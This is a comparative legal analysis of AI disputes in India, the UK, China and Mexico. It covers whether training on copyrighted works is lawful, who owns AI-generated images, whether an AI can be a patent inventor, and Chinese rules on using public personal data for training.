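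Legislation might not reduce the differences between countries. India's committee would abolish copyright owners' right to refuse, while Canada's would strengthen it. Australia ruled out a free exception for data mining in October 2025 and, if the Digital Creators Coalition is right, is now considering compulsory licences. Legislatures may well diverge further than courts, because they can replace existing laws that judges have to work within and that often resemble those of other countries.

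Copyright is also territorial, so each country's act generally governs copying within its borders. OpenAI is relying on this in Delhi, where it asked the court in a filing of 21 November 2026 to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). The court had listed the appeal for 5 December. Reuters reports that AI companies are fighting worldwide over whether publishers can sue wherever people use a chatbot or only where the company built it. If OpenAI wins, an Indian court could still judge what ChatGPT tells Indian users, but Indian rules on training would apply mainly to companies that train in India, which are often smaller.

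Even if a ruling covers foreign training, a claimant can collect damages only where the company has assets or where a foreign court agrees to enforce the judgment. When the DPIIT committee decided not to restrict injunctions, it feared that owners would struggle to make an uncooperative developer pay, especially if both the developer and the training were outside India.

That leaves an order to stop offering the service in the country, which is the remedy with the most force against a foreign developer. But a judge has good reason to avoid such an order, because it would also cut off local users. The likely harm to them was one of Justice Bansal's reasons for refusing an injunction.

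A developer can also comply with little effort by blocking a website or filtering answers in one country. Removing one publisher's articles from a trained model is much harder and may mean training it again. According to SpicyIP, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT's search function from drawing on ANI's websites during ANI's suit. It did so before any ruling, which suggests that even a pending case can affect a company's behaviour. But the change affected only retrieval, not what the model had already learned from ANI's articles.

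The argument that national rulings bind little is weaker for companies that earn substantial revenue in a country or have staff there, because they have something to lose. OpenAI defeated ANI's application for an injunction but still appealed to reverse a finding on foreign training, which it probably would not have done if it thought Indian rulings were harmless.

Legislatures face the same enforcement problem, though they have more ways around it than courts do. Under the DPIIT proposal, a developer that licensed its model to other businesses would have to ensure that either it or those businesses paid the royalty. An Indian company that built a product on a foreign model might then have to pay, and Indian authorities could enforce payment within India.

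### Where the views part

The case for legislation does not depend entirely on how courts perform. Judges could agree with one another, reach every developer and see their orders obeyed, and still have no means of paying authors who never sued. The rest of the disagreement comes down to three questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **Do courts give the same answers?** Those who trust judge-made rules expect shared technology and borrowed precedents to bring rulings together, while sceptics expect national statutes to pull them apart. Countries with similarly worded laws, such as India and Canada, offer the fairest test.
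- **Can courts reach developers abroad?** A court needs power over the company, and the law it applies must cover what the company did elsewhere.
- **Do developers then change their conduct?** A change made worldwide would count against the view that national rulings bind little, and a filter that works only in the country of the lawsuit would support it.

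## Whether training on copyrighted works is lawful

Few courts have decided whether companies may copy protected works to train AI models. England's High Court never reached the question, and China's Supreme People's Court has put it off. The most detailed answer comes from India, where Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court held in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) that OpenAI could store a news agency's articles to train ChatGPT. All his findings are prima facie, and he wrote that they would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit.

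### A full argument on thin evidence

ANI sells news text and video to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, and earns advertising revenue from its own site. It sued OpenAI in November 2024 over both training and output. The law firm CMS counts 32 hearings. Associations of book publishers, digital news publishers and record companies intervened for ANI, while a start-up, a think tank and a policy forum intervened for OpenAI. Of the court's two independent advisers, Professor Arul George Scaria thought the training lawful, while Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising lawyer, thought it infringed copyright. According to SpicyIP, this was India's first lawsuit over copyright and AI training, so the judge had no earlier Indian ruling for guidance.

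The facts received much less attention than the law. ANI's complaint gave nine examples of ChatGPT answers that it said reproduced its work. All nine concerned articles from August and September 2024, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in April 2022 and GPT-4o in April 2024. ANI offered no other evidence that OpenAI had trained on material from its website. Justice Bansal therefore found that the complaint gave no factual basis for the training claim. He considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily during training. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, an analysis by an Indian intellectual property firm, stresses that the ruling rests on this admission and not on proof that any particular article was in the training data.

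### Storage counts as copying

Section 14 of India's Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it in any material form. Since 1994 this has included "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". OpenAI asked the court not to read those words literally. It argued that storage was only an intermediate step, that no human read the stored text, and that the model took grammar, syntax and patterns of language from it, not ANI's expression. Scaria supported OpenAI on this point because, in his view, the section mentions storage only as a form of reproduction, so storage alone does not infringe. Ramanujan replied that a single stored copy is enough to infringe, even if the developer deletes it after training.

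The judge agreed with Ramanujan. As Intepat explains, section 14 does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and the developer's purpose is irrelevant at this stage. A developer that stores Indian works for training therefore needs a licence or a statutory defence. OpenAI had no licence from ANI, so its success on the training claim depended on fair dealing. If a higher court rejects that defence and upholds the finding on storage, OpenAI's main remaining argument will be that Indian copyright law does not cover what it did on servers abroad.

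### How "private use" came to cover a company's model

For fair dealing under section 52(1)(a), the defendant must have used the work for a purpose that the section lists, and the use must be fair. The listed purposes are "private or personal use, including research", criticism or review, and reporting on current events. OpenAI relied on private use and research.

Parliament has changed the wording of this purpose twice. The 1957 Act protected "research or private study". In 1994 Parliament changed this to "private use, including research", because the government feared that a narrow reading of "private study" would lead to harassment of the public. It added the word "personal" in 2012. Justice Bansal thought these amendments steadily widened the purpose. He had already decided to read the defence broadly, as a right of users.

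ANI objected that a company cannot claim private use when it copies for profit. The judge replied that several other clauses of section 52 apply only to non-commercial use, including those on storage by public libraries and personal copies of computer programs, but this one has no such limit. The neighbouring purposes also protect paid reviewers and journalists. ANI cited two cases in which the same defence had failed for commercial defendants, a publisher of old examination papers and a music streaming service. The judge distinguished both because those defendants had supplied copies to customers and then relied on the customers' private purposes, whereas OpenAI kept the stored articles to itself. This distinction is the most persuasive part of his reasoning about purpose. It also limits the ruling, and Intepat infers that a company would not qualify if it gave outsiders access to its stored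 training data.

His reading of "private" is easier to attack. He consulted dictionary definitions, which cover groups and companies as well as individuals, and reasoned that "private" would be redundant if it meant the same as "personal". He also cited a 2009 Supreme Court judgment, in a case about a ballet, that allowed an educational institution to rely on the clause. He found OpenAI's use "purely private" because it stored the articles in a closed space that only its models could access.

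Ramanujan had argued that this confuses the process with the use. OpenAI trains its models in private, but it does so to produce answers for the public. He added that the Supreme Court had not properly considered in the ballet case whether institutions could rely on the defence. The argument from redundancy also works against the judge's reading, because if "private" already covers individuals, groups and companies, Parliament achieved little by adding "personal" in 2012.

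To decide whether training is research, Justice Bansal used a dictionary definition, "to study or investigate carefully". He observed that research is usually closed and comes before an output, as when a chemist investigates compounds before developing a drug or a judge reads before writing a judgment. Training seemed to him to fit this description. He acknowledged that Parliament could not have imagined language models in 2012, but he applied the doctrine of updating construction, under which courts read an old statute in light of later technology. India's Supreme Court had used the doctrine to admit expert evidence on typewriting under an act of 1872. Justice Bansal also thought that if a robot replaced a schoolteacher, it would be "regressive" to deny it the exception for copying in class.

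Updating construction is most convincing when the new thing does the same job as the old one. An expert on typewriting does much the same work as an expert on handwriting, whom the 1872 act already allowed to testify. It is less clear that a model "studies" an article when software adjusts its parameters, although OpenAI could answer that its engineers are the researchers and the model is the object of their research. The definition is also very broad. Companies prepare most products internally before release, and if that preparation counts as research, much of their internal copying could fall within the listed purposes. Japan's courts can avoid this difficulty because the country's Copyright Act has an exception that covers machine training.

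### Copies from unlawful sources

ANI also argued that fair dealing cannot protect someone who stores an unlawful copy. It relied on an explanation that Parliament added to section 52(1)(a) in 2012. The explanation protects the electronic storage of any work for the listed purposes, including the incidental storage of a computer program, and then adds the words "which is not itself an infringing copy". ANI applied those words to every kind of work, but the judge agreed with OpenAI that they apply only to computer programs, because of where the commas fall. He thought that, on ANI's reading, a researcher could photocopy a page in a library but could not scan it and keep the file.

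This reasoning could help a developer that trained on pirated books, since it removes one ground for denying it the defence. But the case before Justice Bansal did not involve pirated books. ANI's articles were free to read on its website, and ANI did not allege that OpenAI had bypassed a paywall or used unauthorised sources. He also noted that an American court had treated lawfully acquired books differently from copies taken from pirate libraries. Intepat therefore regards pirated and access-controlled material as an open question. A copyright owner could still argue that taking a work from a pirate library is unfair, even if the developer's purpose is one the defence lists.

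### Three questions about fairness

Indian courts have used several tests of fairness. A two-judge bench in Delhi had earlier held that American decisions applying the four factors of fair use have no persuasive value in India. Justice Bansal wrote three questions for the case before him: whether OpenAI used ANI's articles only for training, whether that use competed with ANI or harmed its legitimate interests, and whether ChatGPT serves the public interest. He described them as broadly in line with the Berne Convention's limits on copyright exceptions.

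Justice Bansal answered all three questions in OpenAI's favour. He found that OpenAI had confined itself to training because company documents stated that its models learn to generate new text, not to repeat what they were trained on, and because ANI had given no example of any other use. But ANI could hardly have found one, because OpenAI holds the records. The Canadian judgment on which he relied for users' rights also states that the defendant must prove its dealing was fair. ANI was asking for an interim injunction and so had to show an arguable case, which partly explains why he held its lack of evidence against it, but OpenAI should have more to prove at trial.

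On competition, the judge contrasted ANI's business of reporting and selling news with ChatGPT's many functions, such as translation and research. He found that when users ask ChatGPT about the news, it gives summaries or snippets and refers them to ANI's website. ANI argued that these answers kept readers away from its site and reduced its advertising revenue, but it produced no figures. According to CMS, counsel for the digital news publishers warned that newspapers and digital news would disappear and "only ChatGPT will remain". That forecast about the industry may prove right, but it could not replace evidence of ANI's own losses.

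Justice Bansal, with good reason, did not count OpenAI's unpaid licence fee as harm to ANI. OpenAI owes a fee only if the law requires a licence, so treating the unpaid fee as harm would assume the answer to the question the court had to decide. But ANI pointed out that OpenAI already had licences from the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Condé Nast. If licensing work to AI developers becomes an ordinary source of income for publishers, training without paying will be harder to reconcile with the "normal exploitation" that the Berne Convention protects.

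The public interest question is the least demanding of the three. The judge listed ChatGPT's benefits for education, scientific research, translation and people with disabilities, and concluded that it served the public. He did not ask whether the public would lose those benefits if OpenAI had to pay ANI. Almost any popular product would pass a test based only on usefulness. The judge later mentioned the expense of multiple licences, but cited no figures.

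### Why the claim about ChatGPT's answers failed

ANI's claim about ChatGPT's output depended on memorisation and failed because of the dates of ANI's examples. The judge inferred that ChatGPT had probably found the articles on the web through retrieval-augmented generation when ANI's staff typed their questions. He then compared some of the answers with the articles to see whether ChatGPT had copied a substantial part.

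At the hearings, ANI concentrated on its interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower who won silver at the 2024 Olympics. ANI asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and ChatGPT answered mostly in its own words. When ANI then typed, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said", ChatGPT produced a quotation that matched part of ANI's article and added its own commentary.

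The judge rejected this example for several reasons. He called the second request an adversarial prompt, meaning one designed to manipulate the model's output. He held that a court must compare the two texts as a whole, and ANI's article was much longer than the passage in question. He also thought the quoted words belonged to Chopra's mother. ANI had translated them from Hindi, but he found that the right to translate them was also hers, and ANI had not shown that she had transferred it.

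Parts of this are doubtful. Asking for a speaker's exact words is an ordinary request, and treating it as an attack on the model is hard to justify. A translator's choice of words can also have its own copyright, so the mother's rights in the Hindi original do not determine who owns the English version. ANI might have lost anyway, because the quotation was a small part of a long article.

In another example, ANI had asked ChatGPT for the latest news from ANI's website and received four short items. They reported the same events as four ANI stories but worded them differently from ANI's headlines. Copyright does not protect facts, so the judge found no substantial copying. ANI's counsel did not address the remaining seven examples at the hearings or answer a note in which OpenAI disputed them. The judge did not examine those examples.

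The judgment is less clear about retrieval. Justice Bansal noted that ANI had not pleaded that answers based on retrieved articles infringe copyright, but he still concluded that ChatGPT's retrieval-based answers did not infringe. Intepat reconciles the two passages by reading the finding as covering only the answers ANI put before the court. On that reading, a publisher could still sue over a retrieved article that a chatbot repeated word for word.

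He also left memorisation for trial, where both sides can call evidence. Scaria cited research in which people deliberately tried to extract training images from a model and recovered about 0.03% of those they sampled, mostly images that appeared more than 100 times in the training data. That figure suggests memorisation is rare, but a news agency may be unusually exposed to it because its customers republish its stories, so the same text can appear on many websites. ANI made this argument but had no example from before the training cut-off dates to support it.

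### The licence offer and the refusal of an injunction

In a letter dated 3 October 2024, less than seven weeks before the first hearing, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its news, pictures and video for 7.5 million US dollars. OpenAI argued that money could compensate ANI for any loss, since ANI had put a price on its content. The judge agreed, and thought that an injunction could harm OpenAI in ways that money might not repair.

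Ramanujan agreed with much of this, although he had argued that training infringed ANI's copyright. He told the court that ANI's demand for a licence showed that money could compensate it, and that a blanket injunction would hurt millions of Indian users. The appeal judges could uphold the refusal of an injunction on these grounds without deciding whether training is fair dealing. Developers and publishers would then have only Justice Bansal's provisional view.

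The judge also noted that ANI had not blocked OpenAI's software from collecting its pages, though it could have. OpenAI had itself blocked the site, in October 2024 according to CMS. ANI replied that its customers' websites carry the same stories, so OpenAI could still copy them from there. The judge answered that those customers could also block OpenAI, and may have had commercial reasons not to. This leaves a news agency dependent on its customers to block OpenAI, and they may have little reason to protect its copyright.

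Intepat warns that quoting a price for a licence can weaken a publisher's later claim that damages would be inadequate. A publisher that may later seek an injunction may therefore hesitate to name a price, which makes it harder to agree a licence without going to court.

### ANI's appeal

ANI appealed, and on 15 September 2026 two judges of the same court asked OpenAI to respond. According to Business Standard, ANI argues that fair dealing is narrower than American fair use because section 52 is a list of specific exceptions. It also argues that the exception for "private or personal use, including research" does not permit a company to use copyrighted works commercially on a large scale.

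OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. Justice Bansal required a purpose from the statutory list before he considered fairness, and he did not adopt fair use by name or apply the American four-factor test. The wording of the section also supports him on commercial use. But when he considered competition, he relied on American rulings that training is "transformative", which is a fair use concept. If most internal copying by a company counts as private use or research, the list of purposes excludes little, and Indian law moves closer to the open-ended test that ANI says Parliament did not enact.

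ANI's best argument is probably about the word "private". If the appeal judges limit it to individuals, OpenAI will need to rely on research alone. That could be difficult, because the section treats research as part of private use, not as a separate purpose. *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, by the lawyers Bhalla and Singhal, says the July judgment may become a foundation for how Indian courts approach such disputes. Whether it does will depend largely on this appeal.

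### Why the English court never ruled on training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, so it abandoned its training claim. It also dropped its claim over the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later had wording added to the court's order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn this part of the case and that the court had not decided it.

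The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. British law makes a person liable for importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The rule is easy to apply to a pirated DVD pressed overseas. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion's weights (the model's parameters), because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to produce the weights.

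The judge rejected this in November 2025. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could count. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It was not enough that Stability had copied the photographs while making the model. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the weights as instructions to the software on how to respond to a request. The firm adds that a model may produce a picture nearly identical to one it was trained on without storing that picture.

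This ruling is compatible with the one in Delhi. Justice Bansal found that OpenAI copied articles when it stored them for training, whereas Mrs Justice Smith found that the finished model was not a copy of the photographs. The English ruling may be more useful to a developer that trains abroad, since it allows the company to bring a finished model into the UK even if making it involved copying that British law would have forbidden. The protection is weaker for a model that has memorised works, because a claimant could argue that its weights store them.

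Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally (Tobitt, 2025). A win for Getty might still achieve less than it appears to. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone there downloads the model. The web version keeps the weights on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. Developers could respond by withdrawing downloads and keeping their web services, which would hurt companies that release their models openly more than those that do not.

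### China's rule on training records

The Opinions that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026 leave the lawfulness of training unresolved, as MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) notes. But under the Opinions, a developer may have to produce its training records, though only after a copyright owner has shown that an AI service generated something substantially similar to the owner's work. This rule could affect many disputes.

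ANI lacked this kind of record in Delhi. The Chinese rule would probably not have helped it on the same evidence, because ANI did not show that any of ChatGPT's answers were substantially similar to its articles. An illustrator can use the rule if an image generator reproduces her drawing, but a publisher whose articles improved a model and never reappear in its answers would find it much harder to obtain the records. Even with the records, an owner would prove only that the developer copied the work, and the judge would still have to decide whether Chinese law allowed the copying without permission.

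## Whether anyone owns what an AI system produces

Chinese judges increasingly want records from the people who use AI models, as well as from the companies that train them. A user who claims copyright in a generated picture may have to prove how she made it.

Ownership disputes about AI involve three questions that litigants often conflate: whether an AI system can be an author, whether a person can own an image she made by typing instructions, and whether a patent can name an AI system as the inventor. Courts in China and Mexico have refused to treat a machine as an author, and the United Kingdom's Supreme Court has refused to treat one as an inventor. Whether the person who typed the instructions owns the image is a harder question.

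### How Li became the author of a generated picture

In February 2023 a user named Li made a portrait of a young woman at dusk with Stable Diffusion, the image generator in the Getty case, and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. A blogger named Liu then used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and without Li's watermark. That November, the Beijing Internet Court held in *Li v. Liu* (2023) that Li was the picture's author and owned the copyright.

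Li sent the court a video that re-created the process. Li loaded two freely shared models for portraits of Asian women and typed a list of prompts covering the subject, the light and the look of the film, such as "reddish-brown plaits" and "golden hour". Li also entered a longer list of negative prompts, which describe what the software should avoid, and had copied most of it from an online forum. Li set several parameters, including the image's height, how closely the software should follow the prompts, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point. After seeing the first image, Li adjusted the influence of one of the models, lowered the seed by one, and added prompts such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu used the fourth image.

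Chinese copyright law protects "intellectual achievements" that are original. The Beijing Internet Court found intellectual input in how Li designed the figure's presentation, chose and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the image that met expectations. Li had argued that choosing the model was creative too. The court did not list that choice in its judgment, although the list is open-ended. Its later summary of the case, translated by the National Law Review, includes the choice among the steps Li took.

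On originality, the court gave weight to Li's revisions, which it found reflected aesthetic choice and personal judgment. At the hearing, Li showed that changing individual prompts and settings produced different pictures. The court concluded that the image was not a "mechanical" result that anyone would have reached by following the same procedure.

The judges compared Stable Diffusion to a camera. A smartphone automates most of the process of taking a photograph, but the law still protects the photograph if it reflects the photographer's own choices. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a photographer can see most of the picture before she takes it, while a user who types a prompt sees the result only afterwards. Revision therefore matters more with an image generator, since that is when the user responds to something visible. Li's revisions were modest, and lowering the seed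 by one amounted to generating another random image.

The court also considered commissioned paintings, where the painter is normally the author because she brings her own judgment to the client's instructions. The court reasoned that a generative model has no free will and is not a legal person, so it cannot be the author in the user's place. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because ruling out the model does not make Li the author. If describing a portrait to a painter does not make the client its author, it is unclear why describing the same portrait to software should. A court could instead conclude that the picture has no author. The legal scholar Xi Lin notes that academic writing often rejects copyright in AI-generated content, and that *Li v. Liu* departs from that view.

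The court's reasons for ruling out the model's developer as the author were more convincing. The developer had put its effort into making a tool, had not intended to create this picture, and had disclaimed rights in the output in its licence. The model could not be an author either, because Chinese law limits authorship to people, companies and other organisations.

Li won an apology and 500 yuan, which was a tenth of the sum claimed and the lowest award the statute allows. Liu had shown the court an online offer of more than 12,000 AI-generated pictures of women for 9.9 yuan. When pictures sell for so little, few people will sue over a single image for the money.

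### From effort to proof

A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, also found for the user in a case it announced in March 2025. The claimant had used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make a picture of half a heart floating on water, its reflection completing the shape. The claimant then refined the picture in Photoshop (Technology's Legal Edge, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright*, 2025). The judges logged into Midjourney in court and looked through the successive changes to the prompts, so they did not have to rely on a re-creation (China IP Law Update, *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection*).

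Less than two weeks after that announcement, a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, ruled against a user. The legal blog China Law Insight identifies the case as *Feng v. Dongshan Company* and calls it the first in which a Chinese court denied copyright in AI-generated pictures. Feng had used Midjourney to design three butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and she posted the pictures with her prompts to attract a manufacturer. One of the defendants approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them over several rounds, and made and sold the chairs. Feng sought 200,000 yuan but lost both at trial and on appeal, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

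Feng had kept the designs Midjourney produced after a single round of prompting. The court wanted documents showing that she had made distinctive choices and changes, for example by refining her prompts or adjusting settings, but she could not supply them. When she tried to regenerate the chairs with almost the same prompts, Midjourney produced noticeably different designs. The court took this as a sign that the software's randomness had shaped the originals more than she had.

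In *Li v. Liu*, variation between pictures had helped the claimant. The two decisions are consistent, because Li's pictures changed when Li changed the instructions, which showed Li's influence, while Feng's changed even when her instructions stayed almost the same. But the ability to repeat a result is a poor measure of authorship. Li could repeat a picture by fixing the seed, which made the software follow the same path again. A photographer who photographs a breaking wave cannot take the same picture again, but she is still its author.

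The Beijing Internet Court then became stricter about evidence. A creator named Zhou sued a company, her former business partner, for using a picture of a jewelled cat pendant in its promotions. Zhou had no records from when the picture was made and offered a re-creation instead. The court rejected the re-creation and ruled for the company, and an appeal court agreed, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. The Beijing court held that a claimant must explain, with evidence for each, her creative thinking, her prompts and how she selected and modified the results.

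The same court had accepted a re-creation from Li, who repeated the process with specific prompts and settings, and Liu offered nothing to contradict it. Zhou, by contrast, used a software function that describes an existing picture, so the words came from the finished image and were not the original prompts. The company also argued that both sides had worked on the prompts together, which gave the court a reason to ask who had done what.

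Lawyers disagree about whether these refusals changed the law. Li and colleagues consider the demand for records a new and stricter requirement. Technology's Legal Edge, writing before the court announced the pendant decision, argued that the Chinese courts had applied one principle throughout and that the facts explained the results. The Beijing Internet Court seems to see no conflict, since it published *Li v. Liu* as a model case on 10 September 2025 and announced the pendant decision six days later.

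The second reading describes the principle more accurately, because all these courts asked whether a person's original choices had shaped the picture. But judges have become less willing to presume those choices. In *Li v. Liu*, the court twice relied on the absence of contrary evidence. Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the pendant case, said that the ordinary burden of proof applies to AI-generated work. She added that courts must look closely at each case because generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, and she advised creators to keep detailed records as they work. This closer scrutiny harms a user who worked hard but kept no records as much as a new legal rule would.

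### Whether anyone owns the prompts

In a Shanghai case, a visual art company claimed copyright in its Midjourney prompts, rather than in the resulting pictures. It argued that the prompts were literary works and compared them to screenplays. The company had written six sets of English prompts in 2022, asking for jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. It later found nearly identical pictures on the defendants' Xiaohongshu account, and also found a Midjourney account that had used the same prompts.

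The Huangpu District People's Court dismissed the claim, as TechNode's *AI prompts found not copyrightable in a court case in China* (2025) reported on 7 November. The court held that the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms, with no grammatical structure or narrative, and conveyed ideas, not protected expression. It also worried that protecting short strings of keywords would restrict ordinary language, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). The company would have lost anyway, because it could not prove that the defendants controlled the Midjourney account.

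The ruling does not prevent a user from owning a picture, and a long, carefully written prompt might still qualify as a literary work. But it makes *Li v. Liu* harder to defend, because Li's prompts were also mostly a list of common terms, and the Beijing court counted choosing and ordering them as part of Li's creative work. If such a list contains only ideas, the user's expression has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from how she revises and selects pictures. That would explain why Chinese courts now pay so much attention to the record of revisions.

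MLex reports that the Supreme People's Court's Opinions leave the copyright status of AI-generated content open. The demand for records therefore comes only from local rulings, which courts in other provinces need not follow. A judge in one of those provinces might accept a re-creation like Li's, or might decide that no amount of prompting is enough for copyright.

### Mexico's insistence on a human author

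Mexico's Supreme Court addressed the ownership of AI output in a case that began with a refused copyright registration. In November 2023 Gerald García Báez asked the national copyright institute to register a virtual avatar of himself. When the institute asked what creative part a person had played, he replied that he had given photographs of himself and some instructions to an AI tool called Leonardo so that it would generate the work by itself. Cedillo Molina, in *Derecho de Autor e Inteligencia Artificial en México*, points out that his request was contradictory because he wanted the AI to hold the moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work, while he held the economic rights to exploit it.

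A specialised court upheld the institute's refusal, as did the Supreme Court on 2 July 2025. Mexican copyright law defines an author as a natural person who has created a literary or artistic work. García Báez argued that this discriminated against machines. The Supreme Court found the distinction objective and reasonable because copyright protects the expression of a human personality (Hooper, Pliego and Guerrero, 2025, *Comentario a la sentencia dictada en el Amparo Directo 6/2025*). Mexico's rule is stricter than China's in one respect, since Chinese law can treat a company as an author.

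A draft of the judgment, SCJN's *Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025), also draws on the Berne Convention. The convention does not define an author, but it sets the term of protection at the author's life plus fifty years, so according to the draft, an author must be someone who can die. This reading is sensible, but it only helps to exclude machines, not to decide how much a living person must contribute to a picture to count as its author.

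García Báez had also pointed to British copyright law, which defines a category of computer-generated works that have no human author. Mexico's legislature has not created such a category. According to Hooper and colleagues, the court believed that extending authorship beyond humans would exceed the powers the constitution gives judges. This is an unusually clear case of a court leaving it to legislators to make a rule for AI.

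The ruling may be narrower than it sounds, because García Báez told the institute that the AI had made the creative decisions. That gave up his best argument, that he was the author and Leonardo was his tool, which is how Li won in Beijing. Hooper and colleagues read the ruling as denying copyright to works that lack a substantial creative contribution from a person, and they suggest that Mexico specify in law when an AI-assisted work qualifies. Their firm's English summary, Pérez-Llorca's *Comment on the ruling issued in Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025), similarly describes the ruling as covering works generated "exclusively" by AI.

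The SCJN draft contains a much broader passage, under which anything an AI tool produces falls into the public domain, even if the user pays for a subscription. If that were the law, no amount of prompting could give a Mexican user copyright in the output. But the passage comes from a draft, and Hooper and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the published ruling, so it would be unsafe to rely on it.

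### One image, made two ways

Suppose an illustrator wants a picture of a heron standing in a flooded railway station. She might type a single sentence into an image generator and keep the first result. Or she might start with a picture she dislikes and revise it forty times, moving the bird, lowering the light and removing a train, and save every prompt, setting and rejected image. Suppose both routes end in exactly the same picture, and a café chain prints it on its menus.

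In China, the illustrator who typed one sentence would probably lose, because her position is much like Feng's and she has no changes of her own to show. The illustrator with forty logged revisions would probably win under the approach of the Beijing and Changshu courts, even though the pictures are identical, because she could show a judge what she disliked about each image and what she did about it.

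The number forty has no special significance, since Li made only three changes after the first image. If she had generated forty images from the same prompt, her log would show only that she kept trying and picked a favourite. If she had pasted in a chatbot's suggestion for each revision, the log would look impressive but contain very little of her own judgment. Courts that rely on records will have to read the entries closely as well as count them.

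An illustrator who made all forty revisions but deleted her account before the dispute began might do no better, after the pendant case, than the one who typed a single sentence. Yet she did the same creative work as the illustrator who kept her log.

In Mexico, the institute would almost certainly refuse to register the picture made with one sentence. Whether it would register the picture with forty revisions is an open question. Hooper and colleagues' reading could allow it, since the illustrator made a long series of creative decisions. But they also report the court's view that output generated from human instructions lacks the conscious intellectual involvement of original creation, and her revisions were all instructions. She would have a better chance if she had repainted the heron herself, because she could then point to a part she had made by hand. Her answer to the institute's question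 about her own role would also matter a great deal, as García Báez discovered.

China and Mexico therefore both refuse copyright for AI images made with little human effort, but they may disagree about images that took a lot of work. A publisher that commissions AI-assisted illustrations for both markets could find that it can stop others from copying them in Beijing but not in Mexico City.

### Whether a patent can name an AI as inventor

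Patents raise a separate issue because someone has to apply for them, and the application normally has to name the inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in several countries for patents on inventions that he attributed to DABUS, an AI system he had built.

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court rejected Thaler's case in December 2023. It held that DABUS could not be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 because "DABUS is a machine and not a person", a phrase the SCJN draft quotes. That was enough to defeat the applications. Like García Báez, Thaler had insisted that the machine did the creative work. He did not claim to be an inventor who had used DABUS as a tool, so the court did not have to decide whether a person can patent something she found with a great deal of help from AI. Most companies will care more about that question, since they can name an employee as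 the inventor and have little reason to name a model.

García Báez cited DABUS in Mexico as well, relying on what he called precedents from South Africa and Australia. The draft judgment's response is that intellectual property is territorial. The draft does not mention that both examples concerned patents rather than copyright, and it blurs the difference by describing DABUS as an "author". The Australian example had also lost its force, because an appeal court in 2022 overturned a single judge's 2021 decision accepting DABUS as an inventor.

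South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but no judge was involved. The country's patent office checks whether an application meets the formal requirements, such as having the right documents. It does not examine whether the invention is new, and it did not hear argument about whether a machine can be an inventor. The grant sets no precedent, and a competitor could still ask a South African court to revoke it.

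## What courts allow AI companies to do with personal data

The text and pictures that developers use to train AI contain a lot of personal information, such as names, jobs, faces and illnesses. Copyright gives the people described or pictured little protection, because it usually belongs to whoever wrote the text or took the picture. If someone describes a neighbour's divorce on a public forum, the neighbour has to rely on data protection or privacy law instead.

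Judges mostly apply general data protection laws or constitutional rights to privacy that predate ChatGPT. These laws typically require a company to have a lawful reason for handling personal data, often the person's consent. Judges must therefore decide what consent means for AI and which uses of public information are reasonable. China's highest court has addressed AI training directly, and a Kenyan judge has ruled on a company that paid people to have their eyes scanned.

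### China's rule on public information

Article 6 of the Chinese Opinions of September 2026 covers personal information that people have published themselves or that others have lawfully made public. A developer that trains a model on such information within a reasonable scope generally does not infringe a person's rights unless that person has expressly refused. If the use would significantly affect the person's rights and interests, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

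In deciding what is reasonable, judges must weigh several factors, which appear in the Supreme People's Court's published text:

- the purpose of using the information, and whether that use is necessary and appropriate for what the model does;
- the type of information, how sensitive it is and how its use could affect the person;
- the setting in which the person made it public, and the uses she could reasonably have expected.

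China's Personal Information Protection Law already let companies handle public information within a reasonable scope without consent, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting writes in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (2026). The Supreme People's Court has now confirmed that training AI models can fall within that scope. Judges had long found "reasonable scope" difficult to apply, according to People's Court Daily. One member of the court's judicial committee wanted the Opinions to make both AI companies and courts more careful with personal information.

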